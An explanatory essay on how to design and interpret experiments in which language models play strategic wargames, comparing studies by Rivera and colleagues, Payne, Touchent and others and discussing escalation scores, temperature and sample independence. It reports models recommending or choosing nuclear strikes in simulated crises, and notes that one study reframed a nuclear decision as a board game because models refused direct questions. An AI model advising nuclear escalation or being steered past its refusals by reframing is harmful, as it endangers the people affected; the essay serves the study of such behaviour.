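# Experimental design for studies of AI behaviour in strategic wargames

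## What is an AI wargame experiment, and what kinds of claim can it support?

A wargame is a simulation of a conflict in which the players' decisions affect what happens next. Armed forces and governments use wargames to train people and to think through crises with few or no historical precedents, such as a war between nuclear powers. In an AI wargame, some or all of the players are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Researchers assign a model the role of a national leader or an adviser, run a simulated crisis, and record whether the model negotiates, threatens or attacks. There are now enough studies of AI in wargames that *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) could review a selection of 100 unclassified ones.

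Such a game becomes an experiment when researchers run it repeatedly under controlled conditions to answer a question set in advance. How well the results answer that question depends on what the researchers vary and what they hold constant.

### One turn of a game

In an invented game, two states, Norland and Sudmark, claim the same strait, and Sudmark's navy has just seized a Norland freighter. A language model plays Norland's president. The *scenario* consists of the opening situation, the stakes and the briefing.

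A language model keeps no memory between requests, so anything meant to influence its move must be in the prompt, the text that the game's program sends it. At the start of each *turn*, or round of decisions, the program assembles the prompt from the briefing, the rules, the available actions and a history of what both sides have done. The model replies with some reasoning and then a choice, such as a blockade of Sudmark's main port. Some designs specify what the reasoning must cover. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had each model assess the situation and forecast its rival's next move before choosing its own.

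The next step, which wargamers call adjudication, turns the choices into events. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, distinguish quantitative games, in which players pick from set kinds of move and the rules dictate the consequences, from qualitative games, in which players describe in words what they would do. An ordinary program can adjudicate a quantitative game, for example by applying a rule that a blockade always reduces Sudmark's trade by four per cent. In Snow Globe, the open-ended system that Hogan and Brennen built, a language model adjudicates. It receives both sides' plans and an instruction to combine them into a single narrative. If the instruction includes the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", the model adds events that no leader ordered, such as riots and accidents. The outcome is added to the history, which goes into the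 prompt for the next turn. One complete play is called a *game*, or *run*.

A language model that adjudicates a wargame can introduce escalation itself. If the adjudicator writes that the blockade led to an exchange of fire, Norland's next prompt reports a shooting war, and the missile strike that follows may be due more to the adjudicator than to the player. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this "escalation-through-adjudication" as one of five ways in which open-ended games between models go wrong.

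Two runs of the same scenario seldom go the same way, because the program picks the model's words partly at random. At each step the model gives every candidate word a score *z*, and the program chooses among the words with probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the *temperature*. Near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring word; at 1, it draws from the model's own probabilities; above 1, it picks unlikely words more often. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, set the temperature at 1.0 for most of their models. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the draws, so that researchers can repeat a run or deliberately vary it. Small differences compound, because one different word on turn one can change a protest into a blockade, and every later prompt then includes a different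 history.

Researchers need a measure to compare games. An *escalation ladder* is an ordered list of actions from concession to nuclear war. Payne's has 30 options, adapted from the 44-rung ladder of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. An *escalation score* is the sum of a player's actions, each weighted by its severity. If a protest counts 1, a blockade 10 and a missile strike 40, then a president who protests twice and blockades once scores 12. The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can change which player scores higher. On this scale, a player who orders five blockades scores 50 and one who orders a single missile strike scores 40. If the strike counted 60 instead, the second player would score higher.

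### Descriptive, causal and general claims

Now let the same model play both Norland and Sudmark through 20 games. The briefing adds that a court of arbitration will award the strait to Sudmark after turn ten. In 14 of the 20 games at least one side opens fire. (These figures are invented too.)

"At least one side opened fire in 14 of these 20 games" is a descriptive claim. To support it, the researchers need a rule for what counts as opening fire, preferably one they wrote before looking at the results, and an account of every game they started, including any that crashed. They don't need a comparison, because the claim isn't about what caused either side to open fire.

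"The deadline made this model more likely to open fire" is a causal claim, and the 14 games cannot support it, because the model might open fire just as often without a deadline. The researchers therefore need a second *condition*, meaning a second setting of the factor they are studying. Suppose they delete the sentence about the court, play another 20 games, and count 6 with shooting. The deleted sentence both set a time limit and revealed that Norland was going to lose, so either could have produced the gap of 40 percentage points. This problem is called *confounding*, where a second difference between the conditions could also explain the result. A proper *control condition* would keep the award to Sudmark and remove only its date. Even then, two sets of 20 games can differ by chance, so the researchers also have to ask how large a gap chance could plausibly produce.

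The claim "Deadlines make language models escalate" extends to other crises, opponents, briefing wordings and models, but the 40 games contain only one of each. Playing 400 more games of the same kind would not help support this general claim. The researchers would have to vary the crisis, opponent, wording and model too, without keeping only the ones that gave dramatic results.

Symbols make the gap between the causal and the general claim easier to see. Write *p*(*m*, *o*, *s*, *w*, *d*) for the probability of shooting when model *m* meets opponent *o* in scenario *s* under wording *w*, with a deadline (*d* = 1) or without one (*d* = 0). The causal claim concerns a single difference,

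*p*(*m*, *o*, *s*, *w*, 1) − *p*(*m*, *o*, *s*, *w*, 0),

in which everything but *d* stays put. The general claim concerns that difference across many models, opponents, scenarios and wordings. Its average matters, and so does its spread. An average rise of 10 points could come from two models that each rise by 10, or from one that rises by 50 and one that falls by 30, and only in the former case would "deadlines make models escalate" be a fair summary.

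*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt affects a model's advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a crisis against an opponent that could not retaliate. The nine earlier rounds were the same in every run, so neither the opponent nor the model's own past moves could explain a difference in the advice. Each combination of model, scenario and language was run 30 times. In the scenario where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

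A translated prompt might differ from the original in more than its language, so Touchent kept the English prompt and changed only the language in which the instructions told the model to reason. The launch rate fell from 93% with English reasoning to 37% with Japanese, which is good evidence that the change in language caused the drop for one model in one scenario.

The same data contradict the general claim that Japanese restrains language models. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83% of runs whatever the scenario or language. In the winning scenario, Gemini Flash 3 launched slightly more often in Japanese than in English (85% against 79%). Switching from English to French in that scenario cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53% to 100%. Adding an instruction to reason in English to a prompt already in English raised Claude Sonnet's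 launch rate from 40% to 93%. Testing either prompt alone would therefore have led to a quite different conclusion about the model's behaviour than testing the other.

### How wargames with people became experiments

Wargames with human players had these problems long before language models existed. In the 1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. The article attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. That may be right, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two games also had different kinds of players. They differed in how freely players could move as well, since Hogan and Brennen treat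 them as the prototypes of the quantitative and the qualitative wargame.

Most professional wargames offer no comparison. The designers whom Cohen (2026) describes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* treat a game as a very expensive one-time research project, in which the ending may matter less than how the players got there. This is a sensible way to explore a problem, but a poor basis for causal claims or forecasts. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, object that a single game has no control case and that one measurement reveals little about behaviour that varies by chance. At best, the game shows one possible future, with no indication of how likely it is. Playing a series does not automatically help, because organisers often change the game between sessions. Goldblum and Reddie also distrust the "white cell", the staff who adjudicate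 moves, because they can steer a game, knowingly or not, towards the outcome its sponsor wants.

Their remedy is to borrow the design of a controlled trial. To learn whether hypersonic missiles make war more likely, researchers would run several games in which the players have them and several in which they do not, keep everything else the same, and compare how often someone strikes first with nuclear weapons. They would assign players to the two versions at random, because players differ in career and temperament. If the more hawkish players were all in the missile games, researchers could mistake the effect of their hawkishness for an effect of the missiles.

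*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) argued that online gaming could supply enough human decisions for wargame experiments. The project that followed, SIGNAL, is a five-round game between three fictional countries, two of them with nuclear weapons. Those two had only traditional nuclear weapons in the control condition, while players in other games also had low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse weapons. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues) explains that fixed rules replaced the white cell, the people who umpire a wargame, to remove its bias and let the game run at scale. By the end of 2019 the project had 32 usable board games and 447 usable online games. Goldblum and Reddie report that it eventually found some support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely.

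The approach then spread into political science. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, explained how scholars could design their own games and guard against bias. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a quasi-experimental game about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons with 580 players. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reported that what players knew about a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. A single game could not have shown this, because there would have been no other game to compare it with.

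Randomising treatments gives better evidence about what caused a result in a wargame than about whether that result generalises. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, welcomed the method but doubted that insights from one "road to war" would apply to another, or that people playing a game think as leaders do when millions of lives are at stake.

### What changes when the players are models

Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors define wargames as having human players, which excludes contests between language models. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls it a category error to treat such contests as wargaming, because they yield data about models and not about the human behaviour that drives real wars. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) would widen the definition to include any decision-maker. The two papers' disagreement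 over the definition matters less than their agreement that games played only by models reveal much more about models than about how people would fight. Such games can support claims about how AI behaves, but they can support claims about how a human government would act only if someone has compared the models with people.

Using models as players has large practical advantages when the models themselves are the subject of study. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that cost and scale have long constrained experiments in international relations. Software removes much of that constraint. A tabletop exercise that takes a small group at least twenty minutes took Hogan and Brennen's system less than one minute. League and Dawson say models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would play dozens over months. Experimental control also improves, because a person who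 has played a version with a deadline brings that experience to the control version, whereas a model can play each version with no trace of the other in its prompt. However, the supplier may update the model halfway through a study, so League and Dawson want researchers to pin a single version.

In the notation above, more runs of one model *m* give a more precise estimate of *p* for that model but no information about other models. The 447 online games of SIGNAL drew on a large pool of people, whose quirks partly cancel out, whereas a single model playing 447 games would bring the same quirks to every one. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the simulated world.

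Researchers could try to get a varied pool of players by writing different characters into the prompt. Hogan and Brennen did something close to this, giving the leaders of two fictional countries either a "dove" or a "hawk" persona and playing each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in 1 game between two doves, 4 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 between two hawks. The personas clearly changed the outcome, but the doves were told to avoid war at all costs and the hawks were allowed to start one, so the experiment mostly measures how well the model follows instructions. Hogan and Brennen also caution against trusting the raw probabilities. A persona is a condition that the researcher writes, so twenty personas on one model may behave in twenty ways and still share the model's underlying leanings.

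League and Dawson's own games show how little a small study can establish. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers gave that state the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. Payne, by contrast, had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. League and Dawson do not conclude that goals cause escalation, because they had only a few runs of each version, and because their set-up differed from Payne's both in leaving goals open and in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs of one pinned model in one scenario, varying goals and menus separately, would settle which of the two matters for that model. They leave the question of whether the answer holds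 for other models to a separate and much more expensive study.

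## How were the main studies designed, and can their results be compared?

Two earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect their games to escalate. Rivera and colleagues found that nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. Payne found nuclear use in 95% of games between newer models. These results cannot be compared directly, because the first is a share of actions and the second a share of games, and the two designs differ in almost every other way too. They therefore do not show that language models became far more willing to use nuclear weapons between 2024 and 2026.

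### Eight nations over fourteen days

Rivera and colleagues built a game with eight nations named after colours. The nations are thinly disguised versions of real powers, and their goals clash. For example, Orange wants to expand to its historic borders by any means, and Red refuses to recognise Pink's independence. One language model plays all eight nations in each game. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

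A game lasts 14 simulated days, with one turn per day. On every turn, each nation's model writes up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chooses up to three actions from a menu of 27. It may also send any number of messages. The menu runs from peace talks to invasion and includes two nuclear options, a tactical strike and a full attack, which only nations with nuclear weapons can use. Every action except waiting and messaging changes quantities such as military capacity and GDP by fixed amounts. GPT-3.5 then summarises the day's consequences, whichever model is playing. The prompts describe the players' actions as having real-world consequences and do not mention a simulation.

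The study uses three scenarios: a neutral one with no opening event, one in which Orange has just invaded Purple, and one in which Blue has found malware at its military bases and suspects Green. With five models and ten games per model in each scenario, the study comprises 150 games.

The escalation score sorts the 27 actions into six classes of severity and gives class *x* a weight of 2ˣ − 4. The weights are −2 for de-escalation, 0 for waiting or sending a message, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that holds a military exercise, imposes trade restrictions and opens peace talks on the same day scores 4 + 12 − 2 = 14. The researchers averaged these daily scores across the eight nations.

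All five models had positive escalation scores on the first day, and none became significantly less escalatory over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.87, compared with 9.78 for GPT-4, 4.79 for Claude 2.0 and 4.44 for Llama-2. In some games the score rose by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear strikes per game, once with the stated reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 launched about one per game and Llama-2 about one in every three games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in 30 games each.

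### Two powers on a thirty-step ladder

Payne's games have two players, State Alpha and State Beta, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better nuclear forces, while Beta has a larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The seven scenarios range from a test of a leader's credibility with allies to a warning that the enemy is about to launch a first strike. Four scenarios set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other three have a limit of 40 turns.

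Both players move simultaneously, each announcing an intention and then choosing an action, which need not match it. There are 30 actions: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven forms of diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure, and ten nuclear actions. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war, but the players see only verbal descriptions. Fixed rules then move territory towards the side that chose the higher-valued action, in proportion to the gap between the two values. A lead of five points wins the game outright. A nuclear action also has a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, which raises it by one to three steps. The opponent sees the raised action and does not learn that it was unintended.

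At least one player reached "Limited Nuclear Use" (value 450) in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2. In 76% of games a player went as far as a strategic nuclear threat, and three times a player reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule raised a lesser move by GPT-5.2 to that step. No player in any game chose a concession. GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline.

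| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Players per game | 8, all the same model | 2, usually different models |
| Games | 150 | 21 |
| Length | 14 turns | 16 turns on average, 40 at most |
| Choices per player per turn | Up to 3 actions, plus messages | 1 action |
| Nuclear options | 2 of 27, both strikes | 10 of 30, including threats |
| Consequences | Fixed changes, plus a summary by GPT-3.5 | Fixed rules, plus random accidents |
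| How a player wins | No winner | Territorial lead |
| Main nuclear figure | Share of actions | Share of games |

### Converting actions into games

A rare action can still occur in most games, because each game offers many chances for it. Suppose every action had the same probability *r* of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others. The probability of at least one strike in a game of *k* actions would then be

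1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 took about 570 actions per game, and 0.21% of them were nuclear strikes. If strikes occurred independently at that rate, about 70% of games would include at least one (1 − 0.9979⁵⁷⁰ ≈ 0.70). If one strike tends to provoke another, strikes will be concentrated in fewer games and the true share will be lower.

The averages that Rivera and colleagues published give only a range for the share of games with nuclear use. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per game in the neutral scenario, or 12 over ten games, and those 12 could all have come in one game or been spread across all ten. Over its 30 games in the three scenarios, the number with nuclear use could be anywhere from 3 to 27. For Llama-2 the range is 3 to 11. The share is certain only for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, where it is zero because they launched no strikes. The researchers released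 their data, so anyone could count the exact number of games.

Converting Payne's figure the other way gives a narrower range. Two players over 329 turns made 658 choices. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above, counting only those that had a following turn. This leaves out the 42 choices made on the last turns of games, some or all of which may have been nuclear. The total number of nuclear choices is therefore between 28 and 70, or 4 to 11% of all choices.

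| | Nuclear share of actions | Games with nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13–0.21%, by scenario | 10–90% |
| Llama-2 | 0.14–0.20%, by scenario | 10–37% |
| GPT-4-Base | 6.7–7.1%, by scenario | No count; probably nearly all |
| Payne's three models | 4–11% | 95% |

When both results are expressed in the same unit, 0.2% compares with 4–11% rather than 95%. The gap is still large, but the two percentages are based on different kinds of action. Payne's players make one choice per turn, whereas the eight-nation study counts every message as an action. GPT-4 took about 760 actions per game and Llama-2 about 240. Each nation was limited to three actions other than messages per turn, or 336 for all eight nations over 14 turns (8 × 14 × 3). If GPT-4 kept to that limit, more than half of its actions must have been messages. Sending more messages therefore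 lowers a model's nuclear percentage even if it launches just as many strikes.

Measuring violence as a share of actions instead of a count per game can reverse a ranking within the study. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 committed nearly twice as many violent acts per game as Llama-2 (11.4 against 6.0), but violence made up a smaller share of its actions (2.0% against 2.6%).

The share of games that escalate to a given level also depends on the number of players. In Payne's tournament, at least one player reached 450 in 95% of games, but only 32 of the 42 players (76%) did so. Claude reached it in 12 of the 14 times it played a side, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. This gap can widen as the number of players in a game increases. If each player had an independent 5% chance of using nuclear weapons, they would be used in about 10% of two-player games and 34% of eight-player games.

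### What counts as nuclear use

The two studies define nuclear use slightly differently. Rivera and colleagues count only strikes that a model chose. Payne counts everything from 450 upwards, including the threats "Strategic Nuclear Threat" (850) and "Final Nuclear Warning" (950). Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Up to three of the 20 games may therefore contain no nuclear attack, which would lower the share from 95% to 81%. Payne also counts moves that reached their final step by accident, as happened in both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars.

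Public accounts have confused the measure further. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the figure for nuclear signalling in its headline, then quotes Payne giving 95% for tactical nuclear use. Both figures are in the paper. Both sides made at least a nuclear signal in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached 450, the level for tactical nuclear use, in 20 of the 21. But the two acts are very different, since a signal may only announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

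GPT-5.2's results were very different on another measure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single multiple-choice questions about what a state should do, with no opponent and no later turns. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. The model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of its answers. GPT-5.2 therefore recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9% of its answers to these scenarios, but reached Payne's nuclear-use category in 64% of its games.

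These results are compatible, because a player who would use nuclear weapons on only a small fraction of turns may still use them at some point in a long crisis. The games also put GPT-5.2 in situations that the questions did not, such as losing territory to a rival as the last turn approached. Neither figure alone is a good measure of how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

### Menus, weights and rules

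The two studies differ in their menus of actions as well as their units. In the eight-nation game, a player can threaten a nuclear strike only in a message, which scores zero, whereas Payne's ladder includes threats and demonstrations as separate steps. League and Dawson's first game included nuclear demonstrations but no war. Under Payne's scheme, these would count as nuclear escalation short of use, but the eight-nation menu has no action for a nuclear demonstration.

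A menu also determines what a player choosing at random would do. With 27 actions, such a player would pick a nuclear strike 7.4% of the time, close to GPT-4-Base's 7.1% in the neutral scenario. Rivera and colleagues observe that this model spread its choices much more evenly than the others. Its frequent nuclear strikes may therefore reflect a lack of consistent preference more than an inclination towards nuclear war. On Payne's ladder, a random player would choose 450 or above on one move in five, because six of the 30 steps are in that range.

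The two scales rank similar actions in opposite orders. In the eight-nation study, publicly criticising another nation scores 12 and holding a military exercise scores 4. On Payne's scale, a formal protest scores 3 and large-scale exercises score 40. A model that often criticises other nations publicly but holds no military exercises would look fairly escalatory on the first scale and very restrained on the second.

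A model can have a high escalation score without acting violently. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 with no violent acts, while Llama-2 averaged 4.44 with six violent acts and 0.4 nuclear strikes per game. GPT-4 scored higher because its many mildly escalatory actions added up to more than Llama-2's few grave ones. Rivera and colleagues call GPT-4 one of the two most escalation-averse models and Llama-2 one of the most escalation-prone, which fits the violent acts but not the scores.

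The rules for winning differ too. Payne's players gain territory by choosing a higher step than their opponent, while the eight-nation game has no winner. In Touchent's game, launching is always the best move because it eliminates the opponent and ends the game. Touchent also presented the crisis as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues instead told their players that the consequences were real. The launch rate in each of these games therefore depends on the rules and framing as well as on the model.

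### How far a setting can move the result

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, measured the effects of temperature and prompt wording, which often differ between studies. They re-ran the neutral scenario of the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and played ten games of each version.

With a temperature of 1.0 and the original prompt, the mean escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cut the score to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score to 3.33. The games also became more alike, with scores between about 1 and 5 instead of between 1 and 12. In other versions, the researchers kept the temperature at 1.0 and changed about 50 words of the prompt. Asking the model to write its private thoughts about de-escalation strategies cut the mean score to 2.76, and asking it to think about how to avoid unwanted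 reactions from adversaries cut the score to 4.61. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

Temperature alone therefore roughly halved the score while the scenario, menu, weights and model stayed the same. This casts doubt on a comparison within the original study, because Rivera and colleagues ran Llama-2 at 0.5 and the other models at 1.0. Mistral's score was 38% lower at 0.5 than at 1.0. If Llama-2 responds to temperature in the same way, its score at 1.0 would have been about 4.44 / 0.62 ≈ 7, well above Claude 2.0's 4.79 instead of slightly below it. Llama-2 may respond differently, but readers cannot tell from the published scores which of the two models was more escalatory. Payne's list of models includes their versions but not their temperatures, so readers cannot make a similar adjustment to those results.

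Elbaum and Panter also conclude, more broadly, that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. They tested one small model in one scenario, with ten games per version, which is thin support for that conclusion. They partly acknowledge this when they say that other models need testing. They chose Mistral as a hard case because it had less safety training than the models in the original study, so they expected it to escalate more. But its baseline score of 6.37 was lower than GPT-4's 9.78 and far below GPT-3.5's 20.87, assuming both papers averaged the score in the same way. Their strongest result also comes from a prompt that directs the model to think about de-escalation, so it mainly shows that Mistral responds to such prompts.

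Some changes of wording have smaller effects. Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes to their own game with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, including a ban on messages and a statement that the game was only a simulation. None significantly changed any model's mean score, but removing the nations' goals significantly reduced the share of violent and nuclear actions by GPT-3.5. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that goals drive escalation, although the effect appeared in only one model and on one of two measures.

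### Reporting errors and newer models

Errors in the papers also make their results harder to compare. Rivera and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's score rose "by 256%", from 10.15 to 26.02. The later score is 256% of the earlier one, so the increase is 156%. Payne writes that 86% of games ended in a knockout, which would be 18 of the 21, but a table in the same paper lists 19. He also reports 12 comeback victories (35%) in the text and 8 (38%) in a table. Twelve is 35% of 34 games, not of 21, so the figure in the text may come from a larger set of games. These errors do not affect the main nuclear findings, but they would distort a comparison of growth rates or of how games end.

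Newer models have since replaced all those used in both studies, as Payne expected. Nobody appears to have re-run either design on models from late 2026, and the follow-up studies have changed the game as well as the models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds directly on the eight-nation design but changes the nations, scenarios, actions and models, and adds measures of legal and moral risk.

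*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Its escalation rate is the share of rounds in which a player chooses military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric or withdrawal from the alliance. Hostile rhetoric counts as much as military posturing. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. None of the four actions is a nuclear strike, so the study cannot show whether GPT-5.4 is less ready than GPT-5.2 to use nuclear weapons.

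## What counts as one independent observation, and what does a new random seed add?

A result from Payne's tournament looks far more precise if we treat its 658 choices as the sample rather than its 21 games. The usual formulas for margins of error assume independent observations, meaning that one observation doesn't help predict another. In most wargame designs, only whole games come close to being independent.

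### Why turns in the same game resemble each other

In Payne's game, earlier turns affect later ones in several ways. Every prompt includes the opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns. If a player takes a nuclear action far more severe than the one it announced, a separate "betrayal memory" can keep the event in the opponent's prompts for ten turns or more. Territory accumulates, and forces lost on one turn are missing on the next. The scoring also changes once either side has used a nuclear weapon. Until then, a threat to destroy cities gains no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat, but afterwards it counts in full.

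In one self-play game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another, Claude played itself, one side ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes on turn 5, and the game was over by turn 7. Anyone who had read the first 39 turns of the GPT-5.2 game could have guessed the fortieth, so that last turn adds very little information about GPT-5.2.

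Pooling all the turns also skews averages towards restrained play, because restraint prolongs a game and escalation tends to end it, so cautious games contribute more turns. The GPT-5.2 game has nearly six times as many turns as the Claude game, and the two games that reached 40 turns make up 24% of the tournament's turns. Averaging within each game first, and then across games, gives every game the same weight.

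### The design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the observations in a group are. It is the share of total variation that lies between groups, here games, and not within them. If ρ is 0, two turns from one game are no more alike than two turns from different games. If ρ is 1, every turn in a game is the same and one turn reveals everything. With *m* observations per game, the design effect is

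1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

Payne's 21 games have 329 turns, an average of about 15.7 per game. If the within-game correlation ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14.7 × 0.3 ≈ 5.4, and the 329 turns are equivalent to about 61 independent observations. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 39. The correlation differs between measures, so researchers have to estimate it from their own data. The table also includes Rivera and colleagues' game, which has eight nations in each of ten runs.

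| Correlation within games | Payne: 329 turns in 21 games | Rivera and colleagues: 80 nations in 10 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 329 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 133 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 18 |
| 1 | 21 | 10 |

Making the games longer adds little to the effective sample size, which approaches the number of games divided by ρ as *m* grows. For 21 games and a correlation of 0.3, this limit is 70, so even games of a thousand turns each would raise the effective sample size only from 61 to about 70. The formula assumes games of equal length, and unequal lengths, as in this tournament, reduce the effective sample size further.

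In Payne's wargames, the players issued 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. If the threats were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. But they come from 21 games, or about 13.6 per game. If outcomes within a game have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 4.8, which widens the margin by a factor of √4.8 ≈ 2.2, to about 11 points. The true rate could then plausibly lie between 16% and 38%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because GPT-5.2 issued 241 of the threats and did not play in every game, so most of the threats came from fewer than 21 games.

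### Nations in the same game

The eight nations in a run of Rivera and colleagues' game are not independent either. They share a model, and they all read the same daily summary, so an attack by Orange on Purple can affect every nation's next moves.

The paper gives 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and measures how much the mean varies between samples. It describes the intervals as covering the mean "across these 10 simulations each with eight agents", and the conference version by Rivera and colleagues uses the same words. This wording fits either a bootstrap that resamples whole games or one that resamples 80 separate nation scores. The published text does not show which was used, but the researchers' released code should.

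The answer affects some comparisons between models. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 had a mean escalation score of 9.78 ± 2.20 and Claude 2.0 had 4.79 ± 1.63. Taken at face value, these means are 3.6 standard errors apart, which is strong evidence of a difference. But if the bootstrap drew individual nations and the correlation within games is 0.3, the intervals should be √3.1 ≈ 1.8 times as wide. The gap would then be 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline. GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 would shrink from 6.0 to 3.4 standard errors and would still be convincing.

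Drawing individual nations can also make an interval too wide, because the same eight nations appear in every game. For example, Orange, which is expansionist, probably scores higher in most games than Yellow, which is committed to peaceful coexistence. A bootstrap that picks nations at random will sometimes include more Oranges than games, which could not happen in a real rerun. Drawing whole games avoids both errors, because each game includes all eight nations and their interactions.

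### Ten short games instead of one long one

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) tested whether models negotiate differently in Turkish than in English. Mehmetcik rebuilt the experiment to make its observations independent. Six models play six parties to a maritime dispute based on the eastern Mediterranean. GPT-4o then rates each public statement from 0 to 1 for coercive language and for willingness to concede.

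An earlier version compared a single 30-round game in English with a single 30-round game in Turkish. Each language had up to 30 statements per model, but only one game. If an early insult had happened to make the rest of the Turkish game more hostile, the harsher statements would have looked like an effect of Turkish. No correction can separate these two explanations, because one game per language gives no information about how much games in the same language differ.

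The new version has ten games of five rounds in each language, and every model starts each game with an empty context. Mehmetcik averages each model's ratings within a game before running the significance test. This reduces 586 rated statements to ten numbers per model for each rating in each language, but each comparison now meets the test's assumption of independence.

The effect of language differed between models. Llama-4's average coercion rating rose from 0.645 in English to 0.765 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.480 to 0.185 and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.870 to 0.755. GPT-4o's barely changed, from 0.505 to 0.520, but ten games per language can reliably detect only large effects. One earlier result reversed. Mistral Large conceded more in English in the old version but more in Turkish in the new one. Mehmetcik suggests, among other explanations, that the supplier may have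 updated the model. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the old result was based on one game per language.

The evidence for two of the three large shifts is weaker than the paper states. Six models and two ratings make 12 tests, and a few low p-values will turn up by luck among that many. Mehmetcik therefore applies the Holm correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042, the next below 0.05/11 ≈ 0.0045, and the third below 0.05/10 = 0.005. The paper reports that all three shifts pass, but the printed p-values are 0.002 for Llama-4, 0.005 for Gemini and 0.006 for DeepSeek, so only Llama-4 clearly passes. All three would pass if the correction covered just the six tests of coercion.

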